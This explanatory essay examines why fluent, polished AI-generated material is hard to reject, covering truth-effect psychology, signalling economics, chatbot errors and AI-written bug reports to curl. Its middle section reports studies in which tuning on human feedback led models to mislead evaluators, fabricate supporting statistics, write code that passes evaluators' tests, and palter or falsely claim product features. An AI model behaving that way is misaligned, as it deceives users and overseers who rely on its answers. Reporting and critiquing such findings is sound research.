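# Why plausible AI-generated text, charts and maps are hard to reject, and why polish no longer signals reliability

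## How people use fluency and polish to judge reliability

Most people lack the time, and often the knowledge, to check most of what they read, for example by tracing a statistic to its source or comparing a map with the ground. So they judge reliability by what they notice immediately, such as whether the prose is smooth, the layout is neat and the work looks competent. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, and economists have a separate explanation for why they are often right. Generative AI systems now give the same smoothness and neatness to accurate and inaccurate material.

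Suppose a false claim that the lead in a town's drinking water tripled last year circulates in two versions. One is a forwarded message with two spelling mistakes, a percentage that does not match its own figures and a row of exclamation marks. The other is a bar chart with labelled axes, muted colours and a source line naming the water authority. Most readers would reject the message within seconds, but to reject the chart they would have to find the authority's measurements.

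Spelling and layout are cues. A *cue* is an easily observed feature that people use to judge something harder to observe, such as accuracy. *Cue validity* is how well a cue separates reliable items from unreliable ones in a given environment, so it can fall when the environment changes even if the cue looks the same. *Fluency* is how easily a reader or viewer takes something in. Someone who trusts a bar chart for its looks is following the *visual quality heuristic*, the rule of thumb that something that looks professionally made is probably reliable. The chart may also have a *credible form*, the look of a format that people associate with evidence or authority, such as an official notice or a dashboard.

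A *plausible error* is a false statement or depiction that a quick look does not reveal as false. To reject one, a reader needs the time and knowledge to establish that it is wrong. A reader could settle the matter with the item's *provenance*, the record of where it came from, how it was made and what supports it. Readers have long used appearance as a substitute for that record.

### Fluency as a cue to truth

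According to *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018), people decide whether to believe a claim by considering whether it fits what they already know, is coherent, is supported by evidence, is accepted by other people and comes from a credible source. They can assess each of these by working through the details, or assess all of them by noticing how easy the claim is to process.

The shortcut is partly reasonable, because familiar material is easier to process than new material, and a coherent argument is easier to follow than a contradictory one. But a clear typeface also makes reading easier, and so does being rested. People are sensitive to the ease but rather insensitive to its source. Schwarz describes an experiment in which people who read instructions for an exercise routine in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise itself to be harder.

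The oldest evidence on judgments of truth concerns repetition. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants rated the truth of forty statements, some true and some false. In a later session they rated forty statements, twenty of them repeated from the first session, and gave the repeated ones higher truth ratings. Repetition makes a sentence easier to process, but it also gives people something like a reason to believe it, since they may remember having heard the claim and suppose that it had a source. To isolate the effect of ease, an experimenter has to make a statement easier to read without adding information.

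In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which stand out strongly against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which stand out less. The students judged the fainter statements true at chance level and the vivid ones more often than that, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

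The effect was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports d = 0.13, meaning the two averages differed by about an eighth of a standard deviation. By convention, even d = 0.2 counts as small.

### Learning the cue and unlearning it

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to associate ease with truth because, in ordinary life, claims that are easy to process are more often true. If so, people with different experience should learn a different association.

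Unkelbach tested this by training people. Participants first judged whether easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", were true or false, and received feedback on their answers. For one group, every true statement appeared in strong contrast and every false one in weak contrast. For another group, Unkelbach reversed the pairing. Both groups then judged, without feedback, statements whose truth hardly anyone would know, such as "Methuselah was the grandfather of Noah". The first group tended to believe the statements that were easier to read, while the second tended to believe the fainter ones. In a further experiment, people who had learned the reversed rule from colour also applied it to repetition, and took a statement's novelty as a sign of truth.

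If readers learned from experience to believe what is easy to process, they can in principle learn that ease is no longer a sign of truth, whereas they would be stuck with the link if it were a fixed quirk of the mind. Reber and Unkelbach point to readers of murder mysteries, who know from experience that the easy and obvious solution is never the right one. These readers have learned to distrust fluency in that setting without giving up on it in general.

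Readers who encounter polished errors can stop giving credit for looks without concluding that ugly charts are true. *When Fluency Signals Truth* (Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless, 2014) studied this kind of learning. In the first experiment, 88 students judged 56 obscure statements, all of them true, and received rigged feedback after each answer on whether they had been right. For one group, the feedback always treated legible statements as true and faint ones as false; for the other, it was unrelated to legibility. By the second half of the session, the first group's answers fitted the rule "legible means true" 58% of the time, up from 52%. The second group's answers fitted it 46% of the time, slightly below chance.

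People also applied what they had learned to a different kind of legibility. In the fourth experiment, Scholl and colleagues trained people using text colour, then gave them statements in either normal type or cramped, upside-down type, without further feedback. The group for whom trusting legible statements had worked in training still followed that rule in 61% of its answers, compared with 47% in the other group.

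This result may not carry over to the world outside the lab, for two reasons. First, the students were told whether they were right after each of dozens of judgments, while someone who believes a false chart and forwards it may never learn that it was false. Second, when Silva and colleagues reran Unkelbach's reversed training with 45 students, the reversal worked for colour contrast but not for repetition. Some students trained on colour contrast and others on repetition, where the repeated statements were always false. Afterwards, the colour group called about 46% of the high-contrast statements true and 51% of the low-contrast ones. The repetition group had learned to sort the training items almost perfectly, but when given hard statements they still called 62% of the repeated ones true and 54% of the new ones.

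A second experiment trained students on colour alone, then varied colour and repetition together in the test. The students applied the reversed rule to colour but still trusted repeated statements. The transfer from colour to repetition that Unkelbach found therefore seems to depend on repetition being the only difference people can notice in the test.

### How well the effects have replicated

There is little doubt that the repetition effect exists, though its size varies a good deal from study to study. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after correcting for a shortage of small studies with null results.

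The evidence for the legibility effect is weaker. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies modelled on an earlier one in which statements seemed truer after a sudden switch from faint to vivid type. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation did make reading easier, but it made no difference to what they believed. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

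Related findings are also in doubt. Henderson, in a thesis on truth effects, found considerable reason to doubt that concrete wording makes a statement seem truer. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that it has been difficult to replicate the finding that hard-to-read type makes people reason more carefully.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, offer a reason why repetition should affect judgments of truth more than colour does. They varied both at once, paraphrasing the repeated statements so that the wording looked new. Some people judged how true the statements were, and others judged how attractive they looked. Repetition had more influence on judgments of truth, and visual contrast had more influence on judgments of beauty. Apparently people can tell ease of seeing from ease of understanding, at least when both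 are present, and give more weight to whichever suits the question.

If people arrive at the laboratory with only a weak link between contrast and truth, an experimenter can easily train them in either direction. In two of the experiments by Scholl and colleagues, even the group for whom legibility was a good guide did no better than chance at the start. In that case, Unkelbach's reversal shows that people pick up a new cue quickly, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can drop an old one. Repetition is a better model of an old habit, and its effect resisted retraining.

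Experiments with coloured type don't show how polish affects judgments of reliability, because a well-made report is more than legible. It is also coherent, and it suggests that its author knows the subject. That last inference doesn't depend on any feeling of ease. It depends on who could have produced such a report, and therefore on how much skill and effort the work requires. Separate experiments have tested whether attractive charts and photographs raise belief.

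### Why polish was informative

Before generative AI, articulate prose usually took education and editorial labour. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes polish as having been an imperfect signal of competence, and explains this with the theory of costly signals. A *costly signal* is a sign of quality that people can trust because it is harder for poor performers to produce. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea for hiring. An employer cannot see ability directly but can see schooling. If able people find schooling easier, there may be a level of schooling that only they think is worth the effort.

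Polish can signal reliability when it takes careless authors longer to produce than careful ones. Suppose that looking professional is worth five hours of effort to anyone who circulates a report. A careful analyst with orderly data and long practice with the software can produce a clean chart in two hours. Someone with a muddled spreadsheet and no practice would need eight. The analyst makes the chart and the other person doesn't, so a reader can rely on clean charts without knowing anything about the subject. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two kinds of author behave differently.

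If a careful analyst and a careless one can each make a chart in five minutes, both will make one, and readers can no longer tell the two analysts apart by looking at their charts. This is a pooling equilibrium, and Zhang and colleagues argue that generative AI has created one for written expertise. Economists have since looked for the same change in job applications. The careful analyst's chart is as good as it ever was, but it has lost its value as evidence because other people can now make charts that look the same.

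Polish was never a perfect sign of reliability. A fraud with money could always hire a designer, plenty of sound work circulated in ugly spreadsheets, and skill at layout is different from skill at getting the facts right. Polish and accuracy went together because people who had taken care over one had usually taken care over the other, and because carelessness tended to show in the presentation.

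Zhang and colleagues also report a study of 81 participants who had only the prose to judge by. They gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and accurate texts 5.78, a difference well within chance. The result fits the researchers' account but does not isolate the effect of fluency, since people who know nothing about a topic might also fail to spot a fabrication in clumsy prose.

### How much a polished look should change a reader's mind

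Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on the change. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a reader meets 200 items, half of them reliable, so that before looking at any one of them the reader should give it a 50% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the reliable items look polished and only 20% of the unreliable ones do. Then 80 reliable and 20 unreliable items look polished, and the chance that a polished item is reliable is

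0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.80.

A glance has moved the reader from 50% to 80%, which is a great deal of information for a second's work.

Now suppose that cheap tools raise the share of unreliable items that look polished from 20% to 76%, and that everything else stays the same. There are still 80 polished items that are reliable, but 76 polished items are not, and the calculation becomes

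0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.76) ≈ 0.51.

Judging an item by its polish at a glance now improves accuracy by about one percentage point. A reader who still relies on polish feels 80% sure and is overconfident by 29 points. If that reader accepts everything that looks polished, the number of false items accepted rises from 20 to 76.

Shabbiness also becomes a weaker sign of unreliability. A shabby-looking item had a 20% chance of being reliable under the old conditions, but has about a 45% chance under the new ones, because so few unreliable items still look shabby. A reader who keeps rejecting shabby work will therefore reject nearly as many reliable items as unreliable ones.

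The example holds the number of unreliable items fixed, but people may make more false items when they are easier to make. If there were three unreliable items for every reliable one, and the 80% and 76% rates stayed the same, the chance that a polished item is reliable would fall from 51% to 26%. A reader who ignored polish but still assumed that half of all items were reliable would be badly wrong, because only a quarter would be.

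The reliability of fluency also depends on the mix of true and false statements a person meets. Reber and Unkelbach, who also use Bayes' theorem, conclude that fluency from repetition is a reliable cue to truth, assuming most of the statements a person has met are true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which giving more credence to repeated statements makes a person's beliefs more accurate when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes errs. Neither account shows that trusting repeated statements still works for someone whose sources have become less reliable.

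### The cost of rejection

A reader who stops trusting polish has to put something in its place, and that is usually checking. For a false item the expected cost of rejection is

glance time + (share of false items that pass the glance × checking time).

Every reader takes a quick glance first, which requires little effort. Carefully checking the material that passes requires much more, and that effort grows in direct proportion to the share that passes.

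Suppose a reader has 100 false items, each of which takes 20 minutes to check. If 20% get past a first glance, the reader has 20 checks to do, which take a little under seven hours. If 76% get past, as in the earlier example, the checks take just over 25 hours, and at 95% they take nearly 32. Glancing at each item for half a minute adds 50 minutes in every case. The total grows because more items get past the glance, even though the items are no more false and no single check is harder.

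The formula counts only the false items, but a reader does not know in advance which those are. Reliable items that pass the initial glance need the same 20 minutes of checking, so the total time is higher. The formula also assumes that a check always finds the error and that the reader knows enough to do one. Checking the lead chart might require a phone call to the water authority, and a technical report might need a specialist, whose time costs more than most people's.

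The formula also doesn't mean that anyone will spend the time. A reader with one eight-hour day can do 24 checks, enough to cover all 20 false items that got through at the old pass rate. At a 95% pass rate, 95 false items get through and 71 go unchecked. The reader must either believe those or throw them out unread, along with any sound work that looks the same.

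## Fluent wrong answers from chatbots

Chatbots write wrong answers in the same clear and confident style as right ones. This follows from how developers train the language models that chatbots run on.

### How training produces plausible errors

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty. Truth affects the penalty only indirectly, to the extent that true statements are more common in the training text than false ones.

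A trained model completing the sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in" will put nearly all its probability on a year or a month, because millions of similar sentences continue that way. The correct year for that particular bridge may appear in three documents or in none. A model that has not learned it will still produce a year, and the sentence will be grammatical and specific but wrong.

Errors in computer code show the same pattern. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to programming questions when its free version ran on the GPT-3.5 model. Only 2% of the errors in its code were syntax errors, which a computer rejects at once. Faulty logic accounted for 48%, and another 39% came from using functions wrongly or calling ones that did not exist. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a loop that kept lowering a number until the program divided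 by zero. Each line looked normal, and the fault appeared only when the program ran.

In a second stage, developers tune the chatbot on people's opinions of its answers, usually through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People first score or compare a sample of answers. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, since asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

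Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that raters with limited time overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that imitates these raters will give such answers high scores too.

If 60 of 100 answers are correct, 20 contain an error that raters notice and 20 contain an error that they miss, the raters approve 80. Tuning could raise approval to 100 by turning the 20 noticeable errors into correct answers, which would raise accuracy to 80, or into errors that raters miss, which would leave accuracy at 60. Both changes earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on which is easier for the model to learn.

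### What programmers overlooked in ChatGPT's answers

Kabir and colleagues asked ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and found at least one error in 52% of its answers. ChatGPT made errors in 45% of answers to questions from the most-viewed tenth of the site, compared with 58% for the least-viewed tenth. That fits the idea that a model is more reliable on topics its training text covers often. Labelling the answers for errors, wordiness and other qualities took 216 hours of work, or about 25 minutes per answer.

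The style of ChatGPT's answers gave little warning of these problems. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words than the human writers and 13% more words that suggest confidence or influence. The human answers contained more phrases such as "I guess".

Twelve programmers then judged pairs of answers, one by ChatGPT and one by a person, in identical formatting. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT again. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve blamed ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations, and six blamed their own lack of expertise.

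The programmers rated the human answers as more correct on average (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5) and preferred them 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases, but that figure overstates the problem because the researchers had picked eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had got wrong. More tellingly, the programmers could identify ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time but still missed many of its errors.

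Readers may no longer be able to tell when a text is machine-written. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 154 people to rate short news texts and collected 918 ratings. On average, participants gave human and machine writing similar scores for how machine-made it seemed.

### Whether tuning on ratings makes errors more convincing

A study with twelve programmers and one old model can't show whether tuning causes the problem. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing small models before and after tuning with RLHF. In one task, a model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to consult the story and decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students who knew the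 programming language had ten minutes to judge each one. The students could run each program on their own test inputs.

Tuning raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. On questions the models got wrong both before and after tuning, evaluators accepted the wrong answers much more often afterwards.

| Task, and what the tuning rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before tuning | After tuning |
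|---|---|---|
| Story questions, predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were as diligent with the tuned model as with the untuned one. They used the full three minutes on the story questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. But the errors had changed. Before tuning, an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other, or cite invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After tuning, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was relevant. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer backed by fabricated figures because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

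In programming, the tuned model's wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, while the untuned model's typically failed the first one. The tuned model's code was also harder to read, and evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their tests. So an error can get through without polish if it passes the check people use.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in the code that the software cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The language model could therefore still learn to argue well even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

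Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story-question versions with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. In terms of the earlier example, correcting errors had become an easier way to win approval than hiding them. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The first result therefore seems to have depended on more than one feature of the original setup.

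Wen and colleagues replied, in the LessWrong version of the critique, that many companies' training software also cuts long texts. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to read a long document for every answer. The second point is somewhat persuasive, but they did not mention either choice in the original paper and presented their set-up as standard practice.

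The critique is convincing on the story questions, so those figures are not good evidence of RLHF's normal effect. The programming result is more credible. The software cut off about a third of the programming problems too, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that tuning on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. This leaves a narrower claim, that tuning can make errors more convincing when the model doesn't have the information to answer correctly and the rater has no way to notice.

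*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied such a situation in a simulated shop, where an assistant advises a customer who wants a particular feature but can see only the price. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard to whether they are true. The researchers divided 3,600 scenarios equally among those where the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it. They compared small models before and after tuning for the customer's immediate satisfaction.

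When the assistant had no information, it claimed the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before tuning and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, it still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before tuning and 67.9% after. When the product did have the feature, the assistant said so in 87.5% of cases before tuning and 97.8% after.

These rates imply that a customer had less reason to trust a "yes" after tuning. Since the three kinds of scenario were equally common, the facts supported 87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8), or about 73%, of positive claims before tuning. Afterwards, they supported 97.8 / (97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9), or about 39%. Over the same period, satisfaction went up, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top rating.

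Tuning weakened the link between the model's claims and its "internal belief", so the model had not simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated this belief from the probabilities the model gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. They measured the link with an index equal to 1 minus the size of the correlation between the claims and those probabilities. The index is 0 when claims track the probabilities perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after tuning.

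Some of the resulting answers would pass a sentence-by-sentence check because each statement is literally true, yet they leave a false impression. The researchers call this *paltering*, as when an answer praises a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common after tuning, and the loss to the buyer associated with it nearly doubled.

These effects are probably smaller in ordinary chatbots, because the tuning rewarded only immediate satisfaction. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked rose by only 8–10%. Another language model did the labelling, and its labels matched those of the majority of human labellers 70–90% of the time, but the human labellers hardly agreed among themselves about what counted as misleading.

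### What readers take as a sign of accuracy

Readers may look at the wrong features of an answer even when the model hasn't been tuned to mislead them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people and three models. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most lacked the expertise to judge the harder questions themselves, so they had to rely on the explanation.

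People who read the models' normal explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The researchers then had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A long explanation used to be a sign of knowledge because it took effort to write, but a model can generate another paragraph with almost no effort.

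The same study found that the models' internal probabilities were a reasonable guide to which answers were right, but the normal explanations did not reflect them. When the researchers matched the wording to the probabilities, so that doubtful answers came with doubtful language, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Doubts expressed in a text can also disappear if software summarises or rewrites it before anyone reads it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) simulated this in *Lost Before Translation* with a version of the telephone game. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then passed each result on in the same way, 100 times in all.

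One experiment used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. All ten made the same factual points, but their tone ranged from extremely hesitant to claiming "biological certainty". On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps of the relay, they all scored near 4.4.

Readers found the relayed versions more believable whether the original was hedged or assertive. On a seven-point scale, the credibility of the hedged text rose from 3.78 to 4.42 and that of the assertive text from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also thought the relayed texts expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. Their intention to use sweeteners was unchanged for the assertive text and slightly lower for the hedged one, a difference that could be chance. Their willingness to share the text rose from 3.19 to 4.20 for the hedged version and from 3.10 to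 3.65 for the assertive one. When a claim is false, willingness to share it may matter more than intention to act on it, since a reader can spread the claim without acting on it.

Readers were not necessarily wrong to prefer the relayed texts. The originals were artificial extremes, and a reader has good reason to distrust anyone who calls a finding about sweeteners a biological certainty. A human editor who toned down that claim might have raised the text's credibility just as much. It is more worrying that the hedged text also gained credibility, although nobody had added any evidence.

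In a separate test, relaying a made-up news article shrank it from 195 words to about 50, and only 8.8 of its 26 tracked details survived on average. Place names lasted, but hedges, quotations and percentages mostly vanished within a few steps. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Almost nobody who read the relayed version could name the councilman who had opposed the project. A reader who wanted to check the story would have needed details like that to know whom to ask.

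Readers noticed some of the damage. They rated the shortened article as less informative, and in other tests they found relayed arguments less balanced and relayed personal posts less genuine. They were worse at noticing that a scientific claim had lost its caveats, perhaps because text reads better without them.

### Rarer errors and less checking

Fluent answers are often right, and most of the models in these experiments are old. Even in 2023, 48% of ChatGPT's programming answers contained no errors. Science Media Centre Spain, in an article on how chatbots handle people's false beliefs, describes a later test of 24 models on 13,000 questions. The most recent models were more than 90% reliable at judging whether factual statements were true. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, someone who believes everything it says will be too, which is better than relying on many human sources.

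That record is a good reason to trust such a chatbot. But if readers rate fabricated and accurate texts about equally, as they did in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the prose will not help them find the 5% of answers that are wrong.

A good overall record can also hide weak areas. For *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), Chen, Meng and colleagues asked seven physicians to score four models' answers to questions based on those of diabetes patients. The models did well on facts about the disease and on lifestyle advice, but consistently worse on reasoning about medication, where a mistake could do the most harm. Chen and colleagues call the general problem a "fluency illusion", in which polished language makes an answer seem more authoritative than its medical content justifies.

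Better accuracy may also lead people to check less. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and it gets 20% of them wrong. Having seen so many errors, this person checks 80% of the answers. A later chatbot gets only 5% wrong, and the same person, who now rarely sees a mistake, checks 10%. Assume that each check takes 20 minutes and always finds any error, and that right and wrong answers are equally likely to be checked.

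| | Earlier chatbot | Later chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
| Answers checked | 800 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 5 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 45 |
| Time spent checking | 267 hours | 33 hours |

The later chatbot makes a quarter as many errors, but slightly more errors get past the reader because the chance of catching each one falls from 80% to 10%. To miss no more errors than before, the reader would have to keep checking at least 20% of the answers.

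The numbers are invented, and none of these experiments measured how much less people check as a chatbot improves. Checking less is not necessarily a mistake. Finding one error took an average of five checks, or 100 minutes, with the earlier chatbot, and takes 20 checks, or nearly seven hours, with the later one. The reader in the table saves 234 hours and lets through five extra errors. That trade-off makes very good sense for pub trivia but would be a serious mistake for drug doses. It is also a poor trade-off when one person saves the time and others have to deal with the errors, as with AI-written vulnerability reports to the curl software project.

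The assumption that a check always finds the error favors the later chatbot. Developers and raters can remove only the errors they notice, so the remaining errors may be harder to find than those removed. If a check found only half of them, the reader would have to check 40% of the answers instead of 20% to keep the number of missed errors at 40.

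## AI-written vulnerability reports to the curl project

curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and games consoles use it, in perhaps 30 billion installations, so a serious flaw could expose a large share of the world's devices. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has published figures on its security reports since before ChatGPT existed. They cover a period when many polished reports were fiction and a later one when most were accurate.

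In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Rewards were $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Reports went through HackerOne, a website that runs such schemes, to a team of seven maintainers. Stenberg worked on curl full time, but his teammates might have had only three hours a week for it.

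*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team triages reports, sorting real ones from false ones. Someone usually replies to the reporter within an hour. Several members then read the report and check its claims against the code. If it might have merit, they run any test code that came with it and question the reporter. This takes hours to several days, and most reports turn out not to describe a security problem.

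### Why better-looking reports took longer to reject

The curl project received bad reports before people used chatbots to write them. In January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg counted 415 reports so far, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and 274 were neither. Some people searched the code for suspicious patterns and sent in whatever they found, hoping for money. Stenberg compared their reports to the most stupid kind of spam because the team could spot and discard them quickly.

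That changed when people began pasting in chatbot output. "Better crap is worse", Stenberg wrote, because the team has to spend longer on a false report that looks good and seems to have a point. More false reports also get past a first glance when they look better, so the team has more of them to check.

Stenberg's example was a report from 28 December 2023 of a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. The report was in proper English, proposed a fix, and came from a sender with a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg had read the relevant code three times within nineteen minutes without finding the overflow. He asked where it was, got a series of invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. An earlier false report had taken much less time because its sender mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

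A more elaborate report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, was sent in May 2025 by someone using the name evilginx. It claimed that a malicious server could crash curl and perhaps take control of it through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol for fetching web pages. Under the title "Penetration Testing Report", it had numbered sections with code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, advice on defending against it and a risk rating of "High". It also included output from GDB, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed.

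The details were even consistent with each other. The malicious server sent long runs of the letter A, and the debugger output showed part of the processor's memory filled with 41s, the code for that letter. An expert would expect this if the attacker's data had overwritten something important. The crash supposedly happened in a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3.

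But the function did not exist, and the sender or a chatbot had made up the debugger session. Stenberg said at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, that he had wasted far too much time on the report. Searching the code for a function's name takes seconds, but a reader won't think to do it unless they suspect the name is invented. A reader who assumes the function exists will start with the much harder question of whether it handles the data safely.

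Stenberg recognises machine-written reports by their politeness, perfect English, capitalised titles and bullet points. But these features are a poor reason to reject a report, because someone who has found a real flaw may use a chatbot to translate or tidy the description.

By early July 2025, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of that year's submissions were AI junk and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI was also involved in many of the other bad reports, but the team could not immediately tell. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report.

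At the 2025 success rate of 5%, the team receives 19 invalid reports for every genuine one, and rejecting them takes between 28 and 228 hours. At the earlier rate of about 15%, it would take roughly 8 to 68 hours. Stenberg's times are rough, and quick rejections probably pull the average towards the lower end. But even 28 hours is more than nine weeks of work for a volunteer who spends three hours a week on curl.

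### More reports, and better ones

Stenberg announced the end of the bounty in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), and from 1 February 2026 curl paid nothing for reports. The project also moved its reporting to GitHub, which hosts its code, but found GitHub's reporting system unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on 1 March.

The reports changed after the return. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that almost every report now used AI and that most were very high quality. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the volume had doubled again and the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities.

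In late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. During one stretch in October it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Even at 1.5 hours each, the low end of the 2025 range, ten reports would take 15 hours of work a day.

In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that junk reports had been practically gone since the spring, although every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI. He objects to calling the recent reports slop because they are typically accurate, though far too long.

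Many of the findings were valuable. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the security company Aisle with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person. Its engineers used AI tools and checked the results themselves. By mid-November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 87 in the nearly seven years of the bounty.

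When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, people from more than twenty open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Git, Python and Django, said they had noticed the same change. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who were getting many reports were probably more likely to answer. But these projects have different code and handle reports differently, so the change can't be due only to something curl did.

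### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

The team was confirming about the same share of reports in April 2026 as it had before 2024, but far more of the rejected reports described real bugs. The last column of the table covers a single batch from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects that sign up. Stenberg gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| | Reports up to January 2024 | Reports in 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
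|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15% | 15–16% (in April) | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 19% | about 43% | 80% |
| Neither | 66% | about 40% | 9% |

The middle column combines figures from slightly different periods, so its last entry is approximate. It may include duplicates, because several people often run similar tools on the same code.

A bug is any mistake in a program, and a vulnerability is a bug that lets somebody cause harm. The difference can be hard to judge even when everyone agrees on what the program does. In March 2022 someone reported that a server could close a connection partway through a message and leave curl checking the connection over and over, using up processor time. Stenberg confirmed the bug, but he and the reporter disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. Stenberg decided it was not, because the only programs it seriously affected had set no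 time limit, and a server could already keep those waiting forever by sending nothing.

AI-assisted reports now constantly raise the question of whether a bug counts as a vulnerability. The models find strange combinations of options that make curl misbehave but that hardly any real program would use. Stenberg wrote in an email on 18 April 2026 that, in one week that month, he had confirmed a vulnerability and then changed his mind and called it "just a bug".

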